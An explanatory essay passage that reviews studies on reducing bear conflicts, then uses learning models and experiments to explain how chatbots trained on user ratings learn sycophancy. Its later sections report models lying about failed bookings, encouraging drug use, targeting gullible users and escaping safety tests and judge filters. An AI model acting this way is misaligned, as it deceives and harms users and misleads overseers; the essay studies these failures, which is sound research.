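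Killing a bear stops that bear, but whether it reduces conflict depends on what other bears do. In British Columbia, other bears seem to have moved into the study areas. Coast Reporter quotes a warning in a study from the province that new bears will probably keep moving into places where officers have killed others, "resulting in a continuous cycle of human-black bear conflict".

The longest record, from Minnesota, covers about 63,500 complaints about bears made between 1981 and 2019. Garshelis, Noyce and St-Louis (2020), in *Population reduction by hunting helps control human–wildlife conflicts*, compared these complaints with estimates of the bear population. In the first decade the population grew from about 10,000 to 20,000, and yearly complaints rose from about 1,500 to more than 4,000. The state allowed more hunting, and the population eventually fell by almost half over 15 years,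 and complaints fell too.

Garshelis and colleagues then tested which factors best predicted the number of complaints each year. The best model used bear population size, wild food supply and the state's policy on complaints, and it explained 76% of the variation. Adding the number of bears killed the year before did not improve the prediction. Hunting therefore seemed to reduce complaints only by shrinking the overall bear population.

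This may explain why studies of hunting disagree. Researchers in Wisconsin and Ontario found that hunting more bears did not reduce conflicts. Garshelis and colleagues object that these studies did not test whether conflicts fall when hunting shrinks the population. More recently, The Wildlife Society reported on a spring hunt that Ontario began in 2014 in eight areas with many conflicts. At a sustainable level of hunting, conflicts did not fall, and in some areas they rose. If the hunt left about as many bears as before, that outcome would fit Minnesota's results.

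Hunting on the Minnesota scale is imprecise. The bear population fell faster and further than the state intended, and it has been slow to recover. At about the same time, between 1998 and 2000, the state also stopped translocating bears in all but a few cases, after moving an average of 168 a year. It cut back visits to people who complained, and staff mostly gave advice by phone on how to secure food.

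Complaints dropped sharply during this change, and the number of bears people killed over conflicts fell from an average of 173 a year to 26. Ending translocation clearly did not cause a surge in conflict. But people may complain less once they learn that nobody will come to remove the bear, and there were also two very good wild crops in those years. Garshelis and colleagues say they cannot tell which change mattered most.

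### Locking up the garbage

If bears come to town for food, the most direct remedy is to stop them getting it. *Assessing Ecological and Social Outcomes of a Bear-Proofing Experiment* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) tested this in Durango, Colorado. The researchers picked two pairs of neighbourhoods, one in the north of the city and one in the south, and randomly chose one neighbourhood in each pair to get bear-resistant garbage containers. The other served as a control. The four areas together had about 2,270 homes.

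The team recorded conflicts for two summers before handing out 1,110 containers and for four summers afterwards. Early on collection mornings, staff looked for containers that an animal had knocked over and emptied. Each new container had two latches that residents had to fasten by hand. Every July, staff went door to door in the treated areas to remind people to fasten the latches, and they left written warnings where they found scattered garbage. The experiment therefore tested the containers, education and enforcement together.

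After the containers arrived, the yearly chance that staff would find a conflict at a given home was 2% in the treated areas, 60% lower than the 5% in the control areas. This difference came from both a fall in the treated areas, from about 62 conflicts a year to 45, and a rise in the control areas, from about 67 to 94, mostly in the south.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that bears learned to forage where ordinary containers were still common. If so, the experiment shifted some conflicts to neighbouring areas, and bear-proofing a whole town might reduce conflicts by less than 60%. Across all four areas, yearly conflicts rose slightly, from 128 to about 139. But bears in a fully bear-proofed town would have no easy garbage nearby, so they might have more reason to leave.

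The containers work only when locked, and on average 71% of homes in the treated areas secured their garbage, compared with 51% in the control areas. A home's yearly chance of a conflict was 11% on blocks where 10% of homes complied and 2% on blocks where 90% did. Most of the improvement came as compliance rose to about 60%, with little further reduction in conflicts above that.

The 60% figure is a useful target for city officials, but it isn't a fixed threshold for bear behaviour. Nobody assigned blocks to different levels of compliance, and the blocks that complied most were mainly in the north, where more homes had garages. Johnson and colleagues expect the threshold to shift with the supply of wild food. They note that the figure agrees with an earlier mathematical model of bear foraging. The model predicted that bears would largely avoid city neighbourhoods once people had cut the available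 food by at least 55%, and the edges of town once the cut was at least 70%.

GPS tracking data suggest that individual bears changed their habits. *Bears avoid residential neighborhoods in response to the experimental reduction* (2025) uses data from collars worn by female bears during the Durango experiment. From 2013 to 2016, the estimated chance of a bear using a treated area fell by about 30%, while its chance of using a control area rose by about 10%. The avoidance grew stronger each year, which is consistent with bears learning that the treated streets were no longer a good source of food.

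The estimate of the treatment's effect was based on only seven bears, and researchers could follow only three of them from before the change to several years after it. All three used the treated areas less over time compared with the control areas. Some of the overall trend may also reflect different bears using the city in different years. No year after 2012 had a complete failure of wild food, which would be the hardest test of the containers.

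Durango has since dealt with the problem of unlocked latches by giving self-locking containers, in 2018 and 2019, to residents who had not received the earlier kind. *Bears avoid residential neighborhoods* reports that in 2021, 92% of residents with self-locking containers complied with the rules on garbage. According to Colorado State University, a survey that summer covered 2,048 containers, 98.4% of them bear-resistant. Researchers found 151 cases of a container being knocked over, and in 60% of them no garbage had spilled. The conflict rate was significantly lower than in previous years. The survey had no control area, so a good year for wild food could explain part of the fall in conflicts, but the improvement in locking is hard to attribute to the weather.

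### Signs, visits and written notices

Cities can also try to persuade people to secure their garbage. Baruch-Mordo, Breck and colleagues ran three experiments on this in Aspen in 2007 and 2008, reported in *The Carrot or the Stick?* (2011). Local law already required people to store garbage out of bears' reach, and violators faced fines of up to $1,000 and up to a year in jail. Most conflicts between people and bears there involved bears feeding on garbage, so the team measured whether people secured it instead of asking about their attitudes.

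In the first experiment, the team put signs on dumpsters at 34 of 68 housing complexes and 22 of 42 construction sites. The signs, in English and Spanish, had slogans such as "Garbage kills bears" and photographs of bears climbing into dumpsters. Violations fell just as clearly at housing complexes without new signs as at those with them. At construction sites they fell from 85% to 75% with signs and from 88% to 82% without, a difference too small to credit to the signs. The signs also listed a website about the rules, which received one visit.

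In the second experiment, volunteers went door to door in two of four neighbourhoods with leaflets, magnets and advice. They reached about 90% of the homes, although they spoke to someone at only about a third of them. Afterwards, garbage was just as available to bears in these neighbourhoods as in the other two. Some households switched to bear-resistant containers, but the same percentage switched away from them.

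The third experiment tested enforcement on 67 dumpsters in four alleys in the business district. For three weeks, police patrolled two of the alleys every day but gave out almost no written warnings. For the next two weeks, they agreed to tape notices to dumpsters that broke the rules. Patrols alone made no measurable difference. Even with the notices, the two patrolled alleys as a whole did no better than the other two.

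The team found support for the notices in a different comparison, made after the experiment. At the 18 dumpsters that received a written notice, the probability of a violation fell by about 40%, while the other 49 showed no comparable improvement. This is promising but far from conclusive, because police gave notices only to dumpsters already in violation, some of which might have improved anyway, and the follow-up lasted only two weeks. Still, an owner who received a notice learned that someone had seen the violation and expected a response, which owners didn't learn from the signs or the patrols.

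Aspen also shows how easily a town can credit the wrong measure. After many conflicts with bears in 2007, officials ran an education campaign and passed emergency rules. Conflicts were rare in 2008, and some people concluded that residents had changed their ways, though violations were still common. GPS collars showed that the bears had shifted to areas outside town, in a year when wild food was plentiful.

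### Which measures have the best support

Ranked by the strength of the evidence that they reduce conflict, the measures come out roughly as follows:

1. Securing food. Durango had randomly chosen areas, records from before and after, and tracking data that fit the result. The main doubt is how much of the trouble moved next door.
2. Aversive conditioning, if staff begin early, repeat it and catch the bear in the act. The effect on wariness has support from a controlled trial, but the effect on food-seeking rests mainly on Sequoia.
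3. Hunting heavy enough to shrink the population. Minnesota's record is long, but too much else changed at the same time.
4. Written notices, which have one small comparison in their favour.
5. Signs, door-to-door visits and patrols. Controlled trials found no effect, though better versions might do more.
6. Translocation. Most of the evidence is against it, for the sake of both the bears and the people they return to.

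Aversive conditioning and secure containers probably work better together than this ranking suggests, because the conditioning makes visits to town unpleasant and the containers remove the food reward. None of these trials compared the combination with each measure alone.

Removal is not always necessary. More than half of the food-conditioned bears in Sequoia stopped the unwanted behaviour, and bears in Aspen and Durango moved away from where they had been finding food. Removal still has a role for bears that have become dangerous or that keep coming back after repeated treatment, as 6 of the 29 in Sequoia did. It may be needed more often in places like Lake Tahoe, where there is less wild food to return to. Removing a food-conditioned mother could also keep her from raising cubs on human food, but locking up the garbage would prevent this for every mother in town.

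## How scattered ratings add up inside a learning system

Bears and chatbots both get mixed reactions from people, and what they learn depends on how they combine those reactions. Simple mathematical models of this process help explain how a few people can have a large effect.

### An animal that gets mixed messages

*Predator or provider?*, by Goumas and colleagues, simulates 500 animals that repeatedly meet people from a population of 100. Each person is always dangerous, always neutral or always rewarding. When an animal meets someone, it either stays where it is feeding or flees. The better choice is the one with the higher average payoff, measured in energy:

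payoff from staying = share of dangerous people × energy change from meeting one + share of rewarding people × energy change from meeting one

payoff from fleeing = energy change from leaving the food

Neutral people have no effect on energy. In the main simulations, the animal loses 1 unit of energy if a person is dangerous, gains 1 if the person is rewarding, and loses 0.25 if it flees. If 30% of people are dangerous and 20% are rewarding, the animal loses an average of 0.1 units by staying, which is less than it would lose by fleeing. It should therefore stay, even though dangerous people outnumber rewarding ones.

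The animals do not know these shares and have to learn from experience. Each one has an avoidance value, which is its probability of fleeing from the next person and starts at 0.5. After each encounter that it stays for, the value changes as follows:

new avoidance = old avoidance × (1 − W) + L × W

L is 1 if the person was dangerous and 0 if they were neutral or rewarding. W is the weight the animal gives to its latest experience. With W at 0.1, one encounter with a dangerous person raises avoidance from 0.5 to 0.55. With W at 0.9, the same encounter raises it to 0.95, and a second one raises it to 0.995.

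An animal that flees never finds out what the person would have done, so its avoidance stays the same. If its probability of fleeing is 0.995, it stays for only about one encounter in 200 and can meet many harmless people without learning anything. Goumas and colleagues tested this by making 80% of people dangerous, then cutting the share to 20% after 100 encounters. Slow learners (W = 0.1) adjusted, but fast learners (W = 0.9) kept fleeing almost every time unless they could watch other animals' encounters.

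The rate at which slow learners flee instead drifts towards the share of people who are dangerous, so if 30% are dangerous, they flee about 30% of the time. But an animal that cannot tell people apart does best by always staying or always fleeing. In the example above, an animal loses an average of 0.145 units per encounter by fleeing 30% of the time, compared with 0.1 by always staying.

### The push towards flattery

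Suppose that a chatbot can answer a question in only two ways, honestly or with flattery, and that *p* is its current chance of flattering. The model has a score for each kind of reply, and the standard softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts each score in the direction that would raise the average rating, and the adjustment is larger when a small change in the score would raise the rating more.

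Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give a formula for this adjustment. The push on a reply's score is the reply's probability multiplied by the difference between its rating and the current average rating. The average is *p* × (rating for flattery) + (1 − *p*) × (rating for honesty). Subtracting it from the rating for flattery leaves (1 − *p*) × (rating for flattery − rating for honesty), so:

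push towards flattery = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (rating for flattery − rating for honesty)

If the model can recognise different groups of users from what they write, it can learn a separate *p* for each group. The push for each group is then also multiplied by that group's share of the ratings:

push towards flattering a group = group's share × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (group's rating for flattery − group's rating for honesty)

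Because only the difference between the ratings can be negative, that difference determines whether the model learns to flatter the group or to be honest with it. The group's share affects only how fast the model learns.

The term *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the model flatters half the time and only about 0.01 when it flatters 1% of the time. This is similar to the fleeing animal's problem, because a model that hardly ever flatters gets few ratings for flattery. Unlike the animal's learning, the model's also slows at the other extreme, because a model that nearly always flatters gets few ratings for honesty to compare with those for flattery.

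Mei and colleagues prove that such a learner still approaches the best-rated reply, although this can take a very long time if that reply starts out rare. Their proof assumes the learner knows the exact average ratings. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves a similar result for learners that see only noisy individual ratings. The slow-learning animals, by contrast, settle at a mixture. If flattery's average rating is even one percentage point higher, enough training will make the model flatter nearly every time.

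Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found that the change in sycophancy under this kind of training also contains the factor *p* × (1 − *p*). When training pressure is weak, the direction of the change again depends on whether agreement or correction earns the higher average reward. When pressure is strong, a few flattering replies with extremely high rewards can reverse that direction.

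If every flattering reply earns the same reward and every honest reply earns the same reward, their result reduces to a simple formula for where training ends:

final odds of flattery = starting odds × e^(β × reward difference)

Here β is the strength of the training pressure. The group's share of the ratings does not appear, because the calculation treats each prompt separately. In this idealised case, the system ends up treating a group that supplies 2% of the ratings just as it would if the group supplied all of them.

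Shapira and colleagues also checked the prediction on real reward models, programs trained to predict which replies people prefer. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from more candidates made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

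Unlike these formulas, real language models do not store a separate score for each group. An adjustment made for one group can also affect another, and a large group's ratings may change how the model treats a small group. The simulated animals have a setting that produces a similar effect. At its midpoint, half of what an animal learns about one person also changes how it treats everyone else. A small group's influence therefore depends on how well the model can distinguish that group from others, and on whether training continues for long enough.

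### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are two kinds of users. Ordinary users approve of 60% of honest replies and 50% of flattering ones. Gameable users, who can be led by harmful or dishonest replies to give good ratings, approve of 30% of honest replies and 90% of flattering ones.

If the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, it has to treat everyone the same way. Switching from honesty to flattery loses 10 percentage points of approval from each ordinary user and gains 60 from each gameable user. With *g* as the gameable users' share, the change in average approval is:

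−10 × (1 − *g*) + 60 × *g* = 70 × *g* − 10

Flattery earns more average approval than honesty only when *g*, the share of gameable users, is more than one in seven, or about 14%. If 2% of users are gameable, honesty earns an average approval of 59.4% and flattery earns 50.8%. Training then pushes the model towards honesty even with the gameable users, who would have rewarded flattery, because ordinary users' ratings outweigh theirs.

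If the model can tell gameable users from ordinary ones, that protection disappears. It can flatter only the gameable users and be honest with the rest, which raises average approval from 59.4% to 60.6%. If the model starts by flattering each group half the time, training pushes it towards honesty with ordinary users about eight times as strongly as towards flattery with gameable ones. It therefore needs about eight times as many updates to flatter gameable users 90% of the time as to be honest with ordinary users 90% of the time.

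Someone looking only at the overall approval rate could easily miss the 1.2-point gain, but approval among the gameable users triples. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models learned this kind of targeting in simulations where 2% of users were gameable.

### Who bothers to rate

So far the example has assumed that everyone rates equally often. Suppose instead that gameable users rate 10% of their conversations and ordinary users rate 1%. Out of 10,000 conversations, the 200 with gameable users produce 20 ratings and the 9,800 with ordinary users produce 98. Gameable users are still 2% of users, but they now supply about 17% of the ratings, which is above the one-in-seven threshold.

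| What the model does | Approval if everyone rated | Approval among ratings received |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| Flatters everyone | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Flatters only gameable users | 60.6% | 65.1% |

A model that cannot tell its users apart will now learn to flatter all of them. The developer will see approval rise from 54.9% to 56.8%, although it would have fallen by more than 8 points if everyone had rated. In this example, the model switches to flattery once gameable users rate a little over eight times as often as ordinary users.

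Nobody seems to have measured whether gameable users rate more often, but ratings are rare enough for a small group of users to matter. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google and rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) over nine weeks. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users rated fewer than 2% of an AI research tool's reports, and noted that the raters were self-selected.

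The mix of people who rate can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 for signs that the AI might undermine people's judgement or independence. Such signs became more common, but the researchers could not tell whether the model, its users or the people giving ratings had changed. They suggested, for instance, that as models make fewer basic mistakes, people may submit fewer ratings about those mistakes. Troubling conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings even if they had not become more common overall.

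Implicit signals can capture reactions from more people, but they have biases of their own. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect satisfaction or annoyance in developers' follow-up messages. It found one or the other in about 8% of turns, and annoyance was about seven times as common as satisfaction. Its labels matched human judgement 75% of the time. Even a correct label records only how the user felt, and a user may be happy with an answer that is subtly wrong.

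Users also differ from many paid raters because they judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this produces more sycophancy, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. They did not test this conjecture.

### Harm that comes after the rating

In the example, targeted flattery makes gameable users happier and leaves ordinary users with the same honest replies as before, but it could still cause harm that the ratings don't reflect. Suppose the flattery later harms each gameable user, perhaps by encouraging a bad investment, and that this harm is equivalent to losing 100 points of approval. The rating of 90 then corresponds to a true value of −10, compared with 30 for an honest reply.

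The average score still rises from 59.4 to 60.6, because users rate the reply before the harm happens. The true average value falls from 59.4 to 58.6. Making the harm ten times worse would lower the true value further without changing the score or the training at all. For training to push in the right direction, the formula would need another term:

useful push = group's share × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (rating for flattery − rating for honesty − later harm from flattery)

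In this example, training pushes the wrong way with gameable users whenever the later harm is worth more than 60 points.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found the same pattern in a simulated shop. They trained chatbots to advise customers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Another language model played the customer. When it rated the conversation straight away, the customer's satisfaction rose during training while the value of what it bought fell. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not.

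The researchers also trained chatbots on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome of its decision. They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the advice before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
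| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The study used a narrow shopping task with a known right answer. Later harm is much harder to simulate when someone asks whether to leave a job or a marriage.

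Animal learning can also miss the worst outcome. A bear can't learn from being killed, so Goumas and colleagues left death out of their simulation.

### Changing the users

The calculations so far treat the users as fixed, but a system's behaviour can change who uses it and what they want. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Their main example is a news site that predicts which articles people will click. It can become more accurate by predicting its existing audience's clicks better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict.

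Inflammatory articles may change the audience by driving moderate readers away and attracting more extreme ones. They may also change the interests of readers who stay.

In the worked example, a model that flatters only gameable users gets 90% approval from them and 60% from everyone else. If the gameable users' share rises from 2% to 10%, average approval rises from 60.6% to 63%, even if the replies to each group stay the same. The increase is the same whether ordinary users have left, gameable users have joined or some ordinary users have become gameable.

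A system that benefits from such a change will not necessarily learn to cause it. If training uses only the rating of the current reply, it does not reward making later users easier to please. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden and tested what might reveal it. In one test, a program could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round, although its training counted only the current round. Simple training almost never taught it to do this. But when the researchers trained many copies and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the programs often learned to do it.

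They found a similar effect in a simulated news site. Selecting the best performers made predictions more accurate, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. The researchers had built the possibility of these changes into the simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how easily real readers change. But it suggests that selection between systems can reward effects that each system's training does not reward. A company that compares candidate models by their ratings and releases the winner makes a similar selection, at least if each test lasts long enough for a model to affect its users.

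Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each program between copies of its environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news site. They also stress that changing the inputs can be good, as when an effective collision warning reduces the number of collisions.

Evidence on how chatbots change their users is still limited. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) examines how a model can affect which tasks people bring to it later, within and across conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people's stated preferences stayed fairly stable while the share of its participants who used language models every day rose from 5.3% in November 2023 to 32.3% in September 2025. When the researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.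 But people may be inclined to agree with their own earlier words, and someone can keep saying they want honesty while giving higher ratings to flattery.

If preferences change, it is hard to say which ones a developer should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training methods which assume fixed preferences can end up rewarding an AI for influencing them. It compares eight ways of defining a well-behaved AI, all of which either risk unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious.

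### How a bear's learning differs from a chatbot's

A model trained on user feedback pools the ratings of many users into one set of weights, which serves all of them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single user with no special access could cause lasting changes in how such a model behaves towards everyone. A camper who feeds one bear, by contrast, does not directly affect a bear in the next valley, because bears learn mostly from their own encounters.

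Pooling also affects how the system treats strangers. A language model can learn from thousands of conversations what gameable users tend to write, then flatter a new user who writes in a similar way. Some birds seem to recognise individual people. Mockingbirds, for example, become more likely to mob someone who has disturbed their nest. But in the simulation by Goumas and colleagues, an animal that relies entirely on such recognition knows nothing about a person it has never met, so the ability helps only after many encounters.

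Users are easier to exploit than paid raters because their messages can reveal their individual weaknesses. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters.

Some systems learn from each user separately. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method that uses the feedback in a person's conversations to steer the model's replies to that person, without adding the feedback to a shared training signal. This keeps one user's habits from affecting everyone else. But if a developer trained a separate copy of a model on each user's ratings, a gameable user would supply 100% of the ratings for their own copy. In the worked example, the push towards flattering that user would be 50 times as strong as when gameable users supplied 2% of the shared ratings.

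The other large difference is that developers choose what counts as a reward. They can ignore ratings, ask for them later, or give less weight to people who rate very often. In the worked example, weighting the ratings to match each group's share of users would cut the gameable users' influence from 17% to 2%. This would stop the model from learning to flatter everyone, though it could still learn to flatter gameable users if it could recognise them.

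Developers can also subtract points for flattery. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a model more likely to agree with false beliefs. The penalty depends on reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when a reply agrees only through what it emphasises. Training may also teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. If the penalty fails, the developer can restore an earlier copy of the model.

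## Experiments that train models on user ratings

In theory, ratings push a model towards flattering the users who reward flattery. Williams and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested whether this happens to a language model that has already had safety training. They trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, choosing four settings in which a harmful or dishonest reply could earn a better rating than a good one.

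### The training loop

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never met the same one twice. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, starting from a fresh set of situations.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
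3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They leave out the rest.
4. Training makes replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely. The updated chatbot goes into the next round.

In most runs, each scenario supplied 160 conversations per round, which works out to about 10 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. The researchers repeated the rounds until the average rating stopped rising. They then examined the version with the highest average, since a company would probably release that one.

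Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits the ratings that companies get from users because it can use a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Many other methods need two replies to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Williams and colleagues think the flawed ratings, not KTO, caused their results. They got similar behaviour with a different method that trained only on the best conversations, though more slowly and less reliably.

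### What the chatbots learned

In the therapy setting, users described problems such as drug use, gambling or violent anger, and gave good ratings to replies that supported what they wanted to do, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. It told a chef who had quit heroin after an overdose that taking a small dose before a food critic's visit was a great idea. When a pharmacist considered taking medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets, it praised the plan and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

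In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking software always returned an error, which the chatbot could see and the user could not. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, or suggested that the user might not want to make the trip after all. In one example, the trained chatbot announced a successful reservation even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information.

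In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying cigarettes. The simulation gave users who went ahead a pleasant experience, which could improve their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users then took the risky action much more often. When a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, the chatbot encouraged them to "trust your gut". The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling free, and the chatbot congratulated them.

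In the political setting, the chatbot learned to infer users' opinions from their questions and agree strongly with them, however extreme. Before training, the model was already quite sycophantic on these questions. After training, it answered a question about whether political violence is sometimes necessary by praising Stalin's results.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers, because the original model had behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. They suggest that KTO may be good at picking up small differences among harmless replies, such as a slightly warmer tone about a bad idea, and that repeated training then builds on them.

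### Targeting 2% of users

Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users of a therapy chatbot gameable, because it isn't plausible that every user would reward encouragement to take drugs. The others rewarded appropriate advice. The chatbot received notes about each user, like those a memory feature might supply. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

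When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers gave one trained model two nearly identical versions of a man called Mateo, one independent and one gullible, who had yelled at a colleague and snapped at his wife. The model praised the independent Mateo for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should "assert your dominance".

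The chatbot could also learn which users were gameable without a description such as "gullible". In further tests, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned that users who liked red would reward harmful replies and users who liked blue would not. It learned this faster than it had with the character descriptions, possibly because calling a user gullible had made the chatbot more careful at first.

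When the researchers removed the notes and left only subtle hints in the opening message, the chatbot could not reliably tell the groups apart after one message but could after two. When the opening messages were the same for both groups, leaving only the rest of the conversation to distinguish them, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

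Half the users in these tests were gameable, so the results do not show that a chatbot could identify gameable users from such faint clues when they make up only 2% of users. Williams and colleagues expect a chatbot that is unsure about a user to rely on how common gameable users are. If so, a rare group would be safer when nothing in the notes or messages identified its members. The 2% result is most relevant to products that keep detailed notes on their users.

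### Harm that standard tests missed

The learned behaviour carried over to scenarios of the same kind that the researchers had held out of training, and sometimes to different tasks. For example, a chatbot trained only on the advice setting consistently lied about bookings.

Because of this spread, Williams and colleagues expected standard safety tests to detect the problem. They used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much accuracy on quiz questions changes when users state an opinion about the answer. The second measures how much feedback on an argument, poem or maths solution changes when users say they like it or wrote it. The toxicity test measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. The table gives their results from the conference version of the paper, and higher scores are worse.

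| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The booking model, which had learned to lie, scored exactly the same as the original. The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, and the advice model scored better still. Only the political model and the therapy model trained entirely on gameable users looked clearly worse on some tests.

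The tests may have been sound, but they measured behaviour in situations where these models still behaved well. A developer could look for the harm by having another model review conversations like those used in training, but an outside tester would not normally have access to them. In the study, a reviewing model detected open encouragement of drug use much more reliably than subtle steering.

Williams and colleagues took a therapy model trained on ratings from users, 10% of whom were gameable, and told it to write out its reasoning before replying. This almost never led to a safer answer. In most cases the model justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, even though its training had not used written reasoning. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually produces a reply.

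### Attempts to prevent the harm

One remedy was to mix safety data into every round of training. The researchers took two public collections of human judgements about which replies are better or safer, and used the preferred replies as good examples and the rejected ones as bad examples. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But it gave the therapy model the best scores on two of the three tests in the table and nearly the best on the other, so a company that relied on those scores could conclude that the remedy had worked.

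The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judge the highly rated conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a yes-or-no question, a list of principles, and a five-point scale, on which they removed anything scoring above 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the better ones brought no further gain.

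The booking results show how filtering can go wrong. One user wanted a pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The original model admitted to a technical problem. After ordinary training on ratings, the chatbot invented ticket details and a price of $50. With the judge filtering, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but it told the user that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film before buying a pass. The user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never realise that the advice hid an error.

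The judge could see the error messages, and its instructions stated that users could not and that hiding an error would be deceptive. It still missed much of the steering in the booking and advice settings.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from borderline conversations that the judge had let through, and then produced much worse replies than any it had trained on. Filtering each reply before the user sees it might therefore work better in these settings than filtering only the training data.

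In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole. If the ratings still reward manipulation, removing one form of it may lead to another that is harder to detect. An audience member asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could exclude their ratings. Carroll thought this might be possible, since the trained model sometimes named the traits that made a user vulnerable. But excluding those ratings would not help with bookings, where any user who cannot see the error can be fooled.

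### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the ratings did not come from real people. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to collect real ratings would be expensive and, in these settings, ethically difficult. They argue that real people have similar weaknesses, because they like being agreed with, give ratings before they see the consequences, and cannot see everything a chatbot does. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

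This reply makes the effect plausible but does not show how common it would be, which the researchers say they did not set out to measure. In three of the four settings, the main chatbot and the simulated user were built on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so some of what the chatbot learned may be specific to pleasing that model.

The chatbot was small, but Williams and colleagues repeated the training on three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and problematic behaviour increased in those too. They regard these results as a minimum because they spent less effort tuning the training. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small model, but all of these models are much weaker than the best ones available in 2026. A stronger model might be better at finding vulnerable users, or its safety training might hold up better.

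The researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, because real booking software does not fail every time and people who take up a harmful habit do not always enjoy it. They respond that a chatbot could learn to encourage only the people who are likely to have a good experience in the short term, but they tested this kind of targeting only in the therapy setting. They also tried training on conversations of up to 10 steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether longer exchanges make manipulation worse.

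*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) questions how much of a model's flattery comes from people's preferences. It tracked sycophancy through the whole training process of models whose developers publish every stage. Sycophancy appeared mainly before the models learned from people's preferences, during the initial training on large amounts of text and during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from selected examples of good replies.

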